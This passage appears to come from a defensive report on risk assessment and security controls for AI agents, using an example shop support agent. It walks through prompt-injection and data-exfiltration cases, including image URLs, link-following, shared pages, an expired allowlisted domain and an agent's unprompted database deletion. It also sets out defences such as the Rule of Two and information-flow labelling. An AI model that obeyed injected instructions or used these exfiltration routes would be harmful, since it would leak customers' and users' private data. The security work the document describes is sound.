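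## How this differs from general risk assessment and threat modelling

The shop could also assess its support agent without starting from the agent's capabilities. It could assess the agent's intended use, give the whole agent a single risk tier, look for ways to attack the agent, or start from the losses the shop most wants to avoid. Each method can find problems that a capability register misses, but some lead to specific controls much more directly than others.

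| Method | Unit of analysis | Question | Output | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability mapping | A kind of action | How could this action go wrong? | Controls for each action | Combinations of actions, and harms that depend on who is affected |
| Assessment by use and organisation | The system in its setting | Is this use acceptable, and what duties come with it? | A decision to go ahead, and a list of duties | Which action needs which control |
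| Single risk tier | The whole agent | How much scrutiny does this agent need? | One tier with a standard set of controls | Which action made the tier high |
| Threat modelling | A route into the system | Who could attack the agent, and how? | Attack scenarios and defences | Mistakes that involve no attacker |
| Hazard analysis | An action in a particular situation | When would this action lead to a loss? | Rules about when the agent may act | Losses that nobody thought to list |

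### Assessment by use and organisation

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, groups an organisation's work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Govern, the shop would decide who answers for the support agent's mistakes. Under Map, it would describe the agent's purpose and the customers and staff it affects. Under Measure, it would test how often the agent gives wrong answers or treats people unfairly. Under Manage, it would decide whether to go ahead and which risks to deal with first.

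The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four classes, mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on high-risk ones, requires transparency about some others, and leaves the rest largely alone. Customer support for an online shop is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the shop's main duty would be to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. If the shop's support agent also judged whether customers could afford to pay in instalments, the use would probably be high-risk, because the list includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The shop would then need a risk management process, logs and human oversight, even if the agent's tools had not changed.

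This makes sense for a law that protects people, since being wrongly refused credit is just as harmful whichever tool the agent used. But we can infer little about an agent's actions from its class. If the shop removed the refund tool and the script runner, the support agent would stay in the same class. Khoo and colleagues similarly argue that the Act and the NIST framework set out clear principles but do not examine specific technical measures.

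The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that works with some autonomy and influences its surroundings, which includes agents. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) therefore go too far in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* when they argue that the Act fails to consider agents because it predates their widespread use. The Act does leave a gap, because knowing an agent's class doesn't help a developer choose between, say, a spending limit and a read-only login.

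General assessment settles whether to deploy the agent at all, which capability mapping cannot do. The ARC procedure begins when developers declare their system's capabilities, and by then someone has usually decided to build an agent. IMDA puts the decision about suitability first and advises organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits. It notes that a deterministic workflow, software that follows the same fixed steps every time, may serve some tasks better.

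Suppose 80% of the shop's tickets are questions about where a parcel is. A simple lookup could answer them without being able to make payments, delete data or run code. The shop might then decide that the remaining 20% do not justify an agent. A register of controls would probably not lead the shop to that decision, because each entry is written on the assumption that the agent exists and needs managing.

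### A single tier for the whole agent

The TrustX framework, whose authors also call it ARC, gives each agent one of three risk tiers. An assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. The support agent might score as follows:

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
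|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | Staff can step in but do not approve every action |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides one ticket at a time |
| Temporal coupling | 2 | Each step feeds into the next |
| Action authority | 3 | It pays refunds |
| System reach | 3 | It uses an outside payment provider |
| Blast radius | 3 | It deals with the public |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers the current ticket |
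| Reversibility | 3 | A deletion may be permanent |
| Control authority | 1 | It supervises no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | Data protection law covers customer records |
| Aggregation risk | 2 | It can combine several records about a customer |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Data can leave by email or through a script |

The total is 28 and the average is 2.33, which puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest.

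The average score alone would be a poor way to set the tier, because a high score on one of the twelve dimensions raises it only slightly. An agent that scores 3 for action authority and 1 for everything else averages 1.17. Liu and colleagues' example of a knowledge assistant, a chatbot that answers questions from documents, has the same average because it scores 2 on two dimensions and 1 on the rest. If 1.5 were the only boundary between low and medium risk, an agent could have the worst possible score on two dimensions and still count as low risk.

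Liu and colleagues avoid this with a "critical dimension" approach, in which a single score of 3 puts the agent in Tier 3. Their example is a decision support system that averages only 1.42 but goes in the top tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. They also keep the average, but it has no effect on the tier in practice, although they say it helps separate low risk from medium. Tier 1 requires every dimension to score 1, and any score of 2 is enough for Tier 2, so the tier is the highest of the twelve scores unless the autonomy level raises it.

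Using the highest score instead of an average keeps a dangerous property from being hidden by lower scores, but the tier still doesn't show which action is dangerous. The support agent gets its top scores for action authority because of refunds, for reversibility because of deletion, and for data sensitivity because of customer records. If the shop removed refunds, deletion and scripts, the agent could do far less damage, but it would stay in Tier 3 because it would still read regulated data.

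The controls for each tier are similarly general. Liu and colleagues give third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting as examples for Tier 3. None of these would stop the support agent from paying the wrong customer. A separate checklist partly makes up for this by recording whether an agent processes payments or handles personal information. The answers affect which controls the framework recommends, but they don't change the agent's tier.

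The result also depends heavily on individual scores. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent that makes purchases and payments scores 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". A score of 3 means full authority to execute transactions. Correcting this score to 3 would raise the average only from 1.25 to 1.42, but would move the agent from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The profiles are illustrations, not assessments of real products, and Liu and colleagues accept that users may score the same agent differently.

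A tier is still useful for deciding who needs to review an agent. A company with hundreds of agents can require board approval for only the top tier, since its board can't read a register entry for each one. Liu and colleagues suggest using their framework in purchasing decisions, development reviews and deployment approvals.

They also consider the objection that the framework is too restrictive. Britain's National Health Service, for example, adopted software that listens to consultations and drafts notes despite its high-risk features, and Liu and colleagues credit it with large gains in efficiency. They reply that spotting high-risk features early gives developers time to build safeguards. A bigger difficulty is that the tiers may not separate agents well enough. Of the seven example profiles, four are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1. Even a code autocomplete tool, whose suggestions do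 nothing until a developer accepts them, is in Tier 2. If most of a company's agents end up in the top tier, it can't use the tiers to decide which ones to examine first.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling starts with the people who might attack a system and the places where they could reach it. For the support agent, an attacker could be a customer who wants a refund for a parcel that did arrive, or a thief who wants the customer database. Either could write to the agent in a ticket. The thief might also tamper with the courier's delivery data or steal the agent's credentials.

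For complex systems, IMDA recommends taint tracing, a way of mapping workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. One trace for the support agent might look like this:

1. A thief sends a ticket that contains a prompt injection.
2. The agent reads the ticket and follows the thief's instructions.
3. The agent looks up other customers' records, which its permissions allow.
4. The agent emails the records to the thief.

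The trace shows how two separate entries in the ARC register, prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data, could combine, and where the shop could intervene. For example, software could let the agent open only the record of the customer who sent the ticket.

Developers can start from published lists of threats. In December 2025, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, a list of the most critical security risks for agents. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to it. OWASP also updated a longer reference, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, to match. IMDA refers readers to this longer reference and gives three common threats: tool misuse, privilege compromise and memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory.

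MAESTRO, a threat modelling method that Ken Huang and colleagues published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, which include the model, its data, the infrastructure and the other agents around it. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and between layers. In the data layer, someone might alter the help articles that the support agent consults. In the monitoring layer, an attacker might tamper with the logs to hide a theft. An inventory of the agent's actions could easily leave out the logs, because the agent never needs to change them.

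An attack on coding assistants shows why the source of text matters. As Liu and colleagues report, the firm Pillar Security disclosed in March 2025 that hidden characters in configuration files could manipulate the output of Copilot and Cursor. A capability register can list the risk that files may carry prompt injections. A threat model would also identify which configuration files the assistant reads and who can change them.

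Khoo and colleagues object that threat modelling is highly complex, especially for developers without security training, and that the controls it produces rely heavily on human oversight. IMDA treats threat modelling as a supplement to risk assessment, because specific attack scenarios lead to better-targeted controls. The two positions are compatible. A developer scoring the likelihood of a prompt injection in the ARC register already has to imagine how an attacker would deliver one, so even a short threat model would make the score more accurate.

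Because the method starts with attackers, it can overlook ordinary mistakes. The support agent might refund £200 instead of £20 because it misread an order. The Replit database deletion also happened without an attacker.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from the losses that an organisation wants to avoid, whatever their cause. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed for complex engineered systems, is one such method. It has four steps:

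1. List the unacceptable losses and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The method suits agents because a tool call is a command to another system. For the support agent, the losses might include money, customer data and fair treatment of customers. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the refund command could go wrong in all of them:

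| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when it should | A customer with a valid claim gets no refund |
| The agent gives it when it should not | A customer gets a refund for a parcel that arrived |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a customer's records before refunding her, so it no longer knows how much she paid |
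| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A script that refunds a batch of orders carries on past the affected ones |

Each example leads to a rule. To prevent the third, software could block the deletion of a customer's records until every open refund has gone through. The capability inventory contains both refunds and deletion, and neither action is wrong here by itself, but deleting the records first causes harm.

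STPA can also reveal problems between agents that are each working as designed. IMDA describes a support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent that blocks refunds above a certain amount. The first agent could promise a customer a refund that the second then blocks, even though nobody has attacked either one. Drawing the control structure would show that both agents control the same refunds and that the shop needs a rule for which one prevails.

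This extra detail takes work, because twenty tools would give the analyst eighty combinations of command and type to consider, each of which might be unsafe in several situations. STPA also doesn't normally estimate how likely a loss is, so the shop would have to set priorities some other way. Reserving the method for actions with severe consequences, such as refunds and deletions, is therefore more practical than applying it to every file the support agent reads.

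### Harms that depend on who is affected

Discrimination is easy to miss in a list of capabilities because the action can be the same for everyone. Suppose an agent handles refund claims from 1,000 customers who write fluent English and 1,000 who do not, and the two groups' claims are equally good. The agent pays 900 of the fluent writers but only 750 of the others. Every refund is for the right amount, to the right person and within the agent's permissions, so the harm only appears when someone compares the two groups.

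Controls on the refund tool would not reveal the problem. If staff had to approve every refund, they would see the 1,650 valid payments but not the 350 refusals, because the agent can refuse a refund without calling a tool. The register's entry on unauthorised transactions would not reveal the problem either, because it is about payments that should not happen, and the unfairness is in refunds that the agent should have paid but refused.

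Khoo and colleagues include biased decisions among their hazards, in the category for discriminatory or hateful content. A developer could therefore add unfair refusals to the register, but would first have to think about the customers as well as the action. None of the twelve TrustX dimensions measures fairness. Blast radius concerns how many people an agent could harm, not whether it would harm some more than others. In STPA, the analyst would consider refusals when filling in the row for commands that the agent fails to give, but would notice unequal refusals only if the list of losses included unfair treatment.

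Assessment by use makes this problem harder to overlook, because it requires the shop to identify the people affected. IMDA lists biased or unfair actions as one of five kinds of harm from agents, alongside erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Its examples of biased or unfair actions involve choosing suppliers, awarding grants and hiring. For refunds, the shop would need to compare outcomes between groups and give customers a way to challenge a refusal, neither of which restricts what the agent can do.

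### Capability-based reasoning in official guidance

IMDA's framework combines general assessment with attention to the agent's capabilities. In the four parts of version 1.5, from May 2026, IMDA advises organisations to assess and limit the risks before they build, make people accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It also advises them to return to the earlier parts when monitoring reveals a problem.

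The risk factors come in the assessment. IMDA lists five that affect impact:

- how much error the domain and use can tolerate
- whether the agent can access sensitive data
- whether it can access external systems
- whether it can write as well as read, and how wide a range of actions it has
- whether anyone can easily reverse its actions

Another five affect likelihood:

- how much autonomy the agent has
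- how complex its task is
- how exposed it is to external systems
- whether an outside party provides or operates it
- how complex the whole system is

Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can leak data to those systems or overload them, and the systems can send the agent prompt injections.

Most of the impact factors describe what the agent can do, so a developer could take much of the information from a capability inventory. The domain and the complexity of the task have to come from a wider assessment. IMDA does not weight the factors or combine them into a score. This avoids the problem of averages, but two organisations could reach different conclusions about the same agent.

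In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, published a framework for its examiners that uses similar reasoning (OCC, 2026). It suggests classifying systems by their potential consequences, the agency transferred to them and the degree of human oversight, not by their technical sophistication. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new requirements for banks, and lists reversibility, data sensitivity and the scope of permissions among the other factors a bank might consider.

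NIST's work on controls for agents is less advanced. The agency plans a series of control overlays, using controls from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls, with added guidance, that tailors a general baseline to a particular need. One overlay will cover single agents and another systems of several agents, so the plan divides agents by how many work together rather than by whether they can make payments, delete data or run code.

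NIST released its concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue its first public draft early in the US government's 2026 financial year, which began that October. By 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI and no draft for agents. The page uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order required US agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", not because the overlays apply only to exceptionally capable systems.

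Other NIST work on agents has moved faster. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, which focuses on agents and ways to limit the damage and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST is also publishing a series on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

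A shop that wants ready-made NIST controls for its support agent still has to wait. The planned overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they may help protect customer records from theft or deletion. The shop would need a separate check for unfair refunds.

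## Controls for reading private data and sending messages out

An agent can leak data only if it can both read the data and send it out. The support agent can do both, so the shop should plan its controls on records and email together. For this reason, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends testing capabilities in combination. One of its examples is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent can send in replies, but it has already read the records and may still leak the data by another route.

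### Prompt injection

Some leaks are mistakes, such as an email that goes to the wrong customer. Deliberate leaks often use prompt injection, which works because language models follow instructions in whatever they read. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email or web page all reach the model as one sequence of text. The model therefore cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. In his example, an attacker emails a user's assistant, claims that the user wants password reset emails forwarded to a new address, and asks the assistant to delete the originals.

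Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its safety rules. Developers who confuse the two may dismiss prompt injection as something that embarrasses the model's maker but doesn't affect their own work.

An attack doesn't have to contain an instruction. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the attacker. If it stores the invoice, the harm may come later, when the user asks it to pay. A reply address written in a support ticket creates the same problem for the shop.

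Developers can train models to resist injected instructions or add filters to catch them. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by a team including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The study tested 12 published defences against attackers who could keep adjusting their attempts. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports for most of the 12 gave success rates near zero.

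Newer systems do much better. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions without asking a person about each one. In July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent installs as a routine part of running tests. The attempts came from only 72 scenarios, all for coding agents, so they are limited evidence about an agent that reads strangers' tickets all day. A recent model lowers the shop's risk, but the shop still needs limits that work even when an injection succeeds.

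### Ways out that are easy to overlook

The email tool is the obvious way for data to leave. Willison points out that any tool that makes web requests can also carry data out, because the agent can write the data into the address it requests. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes channels that don't look like sending, such as editing a shared page. The table combines the paper's examples with weaknesses that Willison reported between September 2025 and May 2026.

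| Channel | How data can get out |
|---|---|
| Web address | The agent opens a page whose address contains the data |
| Search query | Hidden text in a PDF could make Notion's agent put a client list into a web search |
| Link | The agent shows the user a link that contains the data, and the user clicks it |
| Message to the user | Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, and images in the email could carry data out when the user opened it |
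| Approved service | Claude Cowork could upload files to Anthropic's servers under an attacker's account |
| Shared document | The agent fills in its part of a page that an outsider can read |
| Deletion | An outsider asks the agent to tidy a list of real and invented records, and its refusals to delete reveal which are real |

Another of Willison's reports, from September 2025, resembles the shop's situation. It describes a leak that Sasi Levi and Noma Security found in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. An attacker could submit instructions through a public form for sales enquiries. When a Salesforce user later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent collected the email addresses of potential customers and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. Loading the image sent the addresses to an outside server.

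Salesforce had restricted which sites could supply images, but its list of allowed sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted sites. Requiring approval for outgoing email would not have prevented this leak, because the agent didn't send any email.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

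Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three conditions:

- The agent has access to private data.
- Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- The agent can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that meets all three conditions, so Willison advises removing at least one. He considers the ability to send data out usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong, but the setting leaves fewer ways to send data to an attacker.

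Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stealing data to changing things. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session, with nothing carried over in its context, requires supervision. This means human approval or another reliable check. Meta illustrates the rule with an invented email assistant:

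| Properties | Supervision required? | How the assistant would work |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | It reads all email but sends only to trusted recipients |
| A and C | No | It reads and sends freely, but in a test environment without private data |
| B and C | No | It reads only email from trustworthy senders |
| A, B and C | Yes | It reads all email, searches the whole inbox and writes to anyone |

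An agent may also switch between pairs of capabilities within a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The reverse order would be dangerous because the agent would already hold private data and could then read a malicious page.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. If the shop had an agent that read public comments and posted on its social media account, for example, a stranger could make it post abuse. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those without private data, so an agent without B should be able to change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files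 in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection, but it makes B much broader than many developers would assume. Most useful agents change something that matters, so most that also read untrusted text have all three properties. A developer who took B to mean only private data would wrongly leave the social media agent unsupervised.

An agent that can both read private data (B) and send messages out (C) is also risky, because it can send a record to the wrong person even when no attacker is involved. Meta says its rule does not cover such mistakes, false answers or excessive permissions, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

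### Information-flow control on one email task

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session. Information-flow control is more precise because software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through the agent's work, and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that does this.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. One email is from her colleague Carl. The other is from an attacker, who also sent it to Ben, and tells the agent to forward Ana's latest email to the attacker. FIDES would handle the task like this:

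1. The software labels Ana's request as trusted and readable by anyone.
2. The agent fetches the emails. The software labels both as untrusted and records who may read each one: Ana, Ben and Carl for the first, and Ana, Ben and the attacker for the second.
3. The software stores the emails in a variable. The main model, called the planner, sees only the variable's name, so the attacker's text can't influence its next step.
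4. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. The attacker's text might distort the summary, but this model cannot send anything.
5. The software labels the summary. It is untrusted because it has an untrusted source, and only people who may read both emails may read it: {Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ana, Ben, attacker} = {Ana, Ben}.
6. The planner asks to send the summary to Ben, and the software checks the request before the email tool runs.

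Two checks are possible. The trusted-action check passes if no untrusted data influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient. The permitted-flow check passes if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

Costa and colleagues note that requiring both gives strong guarantees. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a message go out if it passes either one. The choice affects two of these four cases:

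| Request to send | Trusted action | Permitted flow | If either is enough | If both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to Ben, with the emails hidden from the planner | Pass | Pass | Sent | Sent |
| Summary to Ana's accountant at her request, with the emails hidden | Pass | Fail | Sent | Blocked |
| Summary to Ben, after the planner has read the emails | Fail | Pass | Sent | Blocked |
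| Ana's latest email to the attacker, after the planner has read the emails | Fail | Fail | Blocked | Blocked |

The more permissive rule lets Ana share something with a new person on purpose. Under either rule, the software can ask her to approve a blocked message instead of abandoning the task. The email to Ben could be identical in the first and third cases, so a filter that inspected only the email could not tell the two cases apart. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

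Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023, and CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also uses it. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program before the agent fetches any outside data, and a second model reads the data but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy. These policies can express rules that simple labels can't, but the protection depends on someone writing each policy correctly.

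CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, which rules out some ordinary requests. For example, an agent asked to complete today's tasks from a to-do list has to read the list before it can plan. FIDES lets the planner open the variable, but then treats its later decisions as untrusted. The planner can also query the second model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence, so a policy might allow it but reject free text.

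Kolluri and colleagues' PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES, can also ask the user to vouch for data before the planner reads it. If an email contains ten tasks that each require a consequential action, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action.

Labels don't ensure that the summary is true. The attacker's email might cause the second model to report that the project is finished, and Ben would receive that claim. Costa and colleagues also accept that someone who can watch the order of the agent's actions might infer a little about the data. And if the mail system wrongly labels a confidential email as public, the permitted-flow check will let the agent send it to anyone.

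### How well labels work

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contains prompt injections. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark. However, the checks also block some legitimate actions.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with an agent that must ask a person before every consequential action, since many products already work that way. In their tests with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, the agent without labels completed 24.3% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. Newer models would probably complete more tasks, but the protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to spot attacks.

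Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, is stricter. Its planner writes one complete plan for each request, and software checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA stops instead of letting the planner try again. SPA also keeps labels on stored results, so an invoice marked untrusted in one request is still untrusted in later ones. To test this, Girrens and Wang built AgentDojo-MQ, which extends AgentDojo to tasks that span several requests.

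Shim and colleagues study leaks that involve no prompt injection. In one scenario, a woman tries to get her ex-husband's mental health diagnosis from an agent that can access it. The agent's prompt tells it to check identity and get consent whenever someone requests information. She sets up a shared page and asks the agent to add its professional notes. The model treats this as ordinary teamwork, so it doesn't start the checks. This and two similar attacks leaked 43.8–75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for the attacks that the prompt's designers had found.

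FlowSeal labels records by owner and checks every write or share. The checks run outside the agent's model, and a separate model that doesn't see the conversation compares the proposed output with the protected records. In its developers' tests on live Gmail and Notion accounts, the rate of leaks through selective deletion was 34.7% with an existing defence and zero with FlowSeal.

| System | Test | Successful attacks or leaks | Tasks completed | Comparison |
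|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo | None | 50.1% without approvals | 24.3% without labels |
| PRUDENTIA | AgentDojo | None | 59.1% without approvals | 24.3% without labels |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% without the checks |
| SPA | AgentDojo-MQ | 0.2% | 35.3% | 62.5% without the checks |
| FlowSeal | Privacy benchmarks | 0–3.3% of private items | 72.4% | 75.9% for the best other defence |

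The set-ups differ, so each row is best compared with its own baseline. SPA loses almost half of its completed tasks, mainly because its checks forbid using outside data to decide an important action, which many legitimate tasks do. FlowSeal loses a much smaller share, but Shim and colleagues leave prompt injection out of its scope, so a shop would need other protection against that.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with data that passes between agents. In the paper's example, one agent reads payroll data, a second puts it into a budget report, and a third emails the report to a customer. Each step looks normal to the agent that takes it. OpenAgentFlow records where sensitive values came from and checks each action just before it takes effect, whichever agent proposed it.

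On 1,220 single actions taken from AgentDojo runs, the system stopped 340 of the 352 unsafe ones and wrongly interfered with 17 of the 868 safe ones. These results measure judgements about individual actions, so they can't be compared with the completion rates above. Fixed rules settle many cases, but a language model made the final decision on 41% of the actions. The system can also miss disguised values, and it cannot check actions that bypass it. An attacker who keeps trying may eventually find an unsafe action that gets through.

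### Simpler controls

Most small companies won't build a labelling system, but they can copy parts of one. A recipient allowlist, which limits messages to approved addresses, works well for an agent that writes only to a few colleagues. It works less well for customer support, where each customer may receive their own data but nobody else's. Attackers must also be unable to read or take over any destination on the list. Salesforce's expired domain and the Anthropic servers that Claude Cowork could reach did not meet this requirement.

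Meta recommends a similar limit on web requests, allowing the agent to open addresses that trusted sources return but not ones it has constructed itself. Small exceptions can make such a limit ineffective. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that came from the user or a search, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out its user's name, city and employer by following the links. Anthropic had removed this exception by July 2026.

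Drafts let a person catch a wrong recipient or an unnecessary detail, although people don't always review carefully. The shop should display drafts without loading outside images, because Copilot Cowork's messages could leak data as soon as the user opened them.

Message templates leave less to review because the agent chooses a standard message and software fills in the order number and delivery date from the database. A template with a large free-text box loses most of this benefit.

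Redaction removes private details before the model sees them, so an injection can't extract them from the model. If the agent still needs some of those details, such as a delivery address, the model can write a placeholder that software replaces with the real value when sending the email. These placeholders resemble the variables in FIDES, but are much easier to build for a few fixed fields.

Telling recipients that an AI system wrote the message gives them a reason to question a strange promise or ask for a member of staff. It also helps the shop meet its duty under the EU AI Act, but it won't stop a leak.

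### The support agent's records and email

The support agent has all three of Meta's properties. It has to read tickets from strangers to do its job, so the shop has to restrict which records the agent can open and where it can send messages.

| Step | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a record | Software provides only the record of the customer who logged in to send the ticket | An injection can't reach other customers' data |
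| Show it to the model | Software removes payment details and staff notes, and replaces the home address with a placeholder | The model can't reveal what it hasn't seen |
| Choose the recipient | Software uses the email address on the customer's account, never one from the ticket | An attacker can't redirect the reply |
| Write the email | The agent uses templates for parcel updates and refund confirmations, and drafts other replies for staff | Most messages have no room for extra data or invented promises |
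| Send it | Software removes images and outside links, and adds a notice that an AI system wrote the message | Hidden web requests can't carry data out |
| Close the ticket | Software clears the agent's memory of the conversation | Text from one ticket can't affect the next |

With these controls, a thief could still put an injection in a ticket, but the agent could open only the thief's record and reply only to the thief's address. Some tickets involve two customers, such as a gift that one bought for the other. Only staff and the customer concerned may read a customer's record, so only staff may read a message that draws on both customers' records. The shop should have a staff member handle those tickets.

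A thief who has taken over a customer's account could still ask for that customer's data, so the shop should ask for a fresh login before the agent reveals anything sensitive. The scripts are a bigger gap, because a script that can query the whole database or contact outside servers can bypass every control in the table.

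## Controls for running code and exploiting vulnerabilities

The support agent's scripts can bypass its email controls because the shop has not yet limited what a script may open or contact. The harm a script could do depends partly on the agent's permission to run code, which the shop grants when it connects the script tool, and partly on the agent's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which comes with the model.

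An agent can have the ability to run code without the skill to exploit vulnerabilities, or vice versa. A model with no hacking skill can still delete everything in a database if its script has a login that allows deletion. A model that is highly skilled at hacking but has no code tool can't run an attack itself, but it can explain a vulnerability to a user who can.

Running code and exploiting vulnerabilities need different controls. The shop can use its own settings to limit permission to run code, and can check those limits by reading the settings. It can change the model's skill at exploiting vulnerabilities only by choosing another model, and measuring that skill takes specialised tests, so the model's developer has to supply most of the controls on exploitation. The ARC framework's thirteen capabilities include code execution but not exploitation, so a shop that relies on the register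 may never consider exploitation.

An agent skilled at exploiting vulnerabilities may also gain access that nobody granted, for example by using a flaw it finds in the one internal server it is allowed to contact. An inventory based only on permissions would then understate what the agent can do.

### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is an enforced control, since the operating system or a virtual machine applies the limits whatever the model writes. It usually has three boundaries:

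| Boundary | Typical rule | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Code can read and write only in one working folder | Reading private files or overwriting unrelated ones |
| Network | Code can make no connections, or only to listed addresses | Sending data out, fetching malicious code, attacking other people's systems |
| Credentials | The sandbox contains no passwords or access keys | Using the agent's accounts to change databases or move money |

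Each boundary depends on the others, as Anthropic explained in October 2025 when it described the sandbox it had added to Claude Code. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's influence could find private keys in the user's files and send them out. Without file limits, it could change files outside the sandbox and use them to regain network access. The limits also cover any program a command starts, so a script can't avoid them by launching another.

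In the version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers, the credentials for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds them. A separate program checks the agent's requests and attaches the credentials only to those it allows. It can check, for example, that the agent is sending changes to the right branch of the repository.

Developers usually turn off network access by default because most scripts only process data the agent already has and don't need it. If a script needs extra software packages, someone can install them before the agent starts work. The 2025 cloud version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex allowed internet access during set-up, then blocked it by default while the agent ran. Allowing access only to a list of approved addresses is a compromise, but an approved service can still carry data out, as Claude Cowork's access to Anthropic's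 servers showed.

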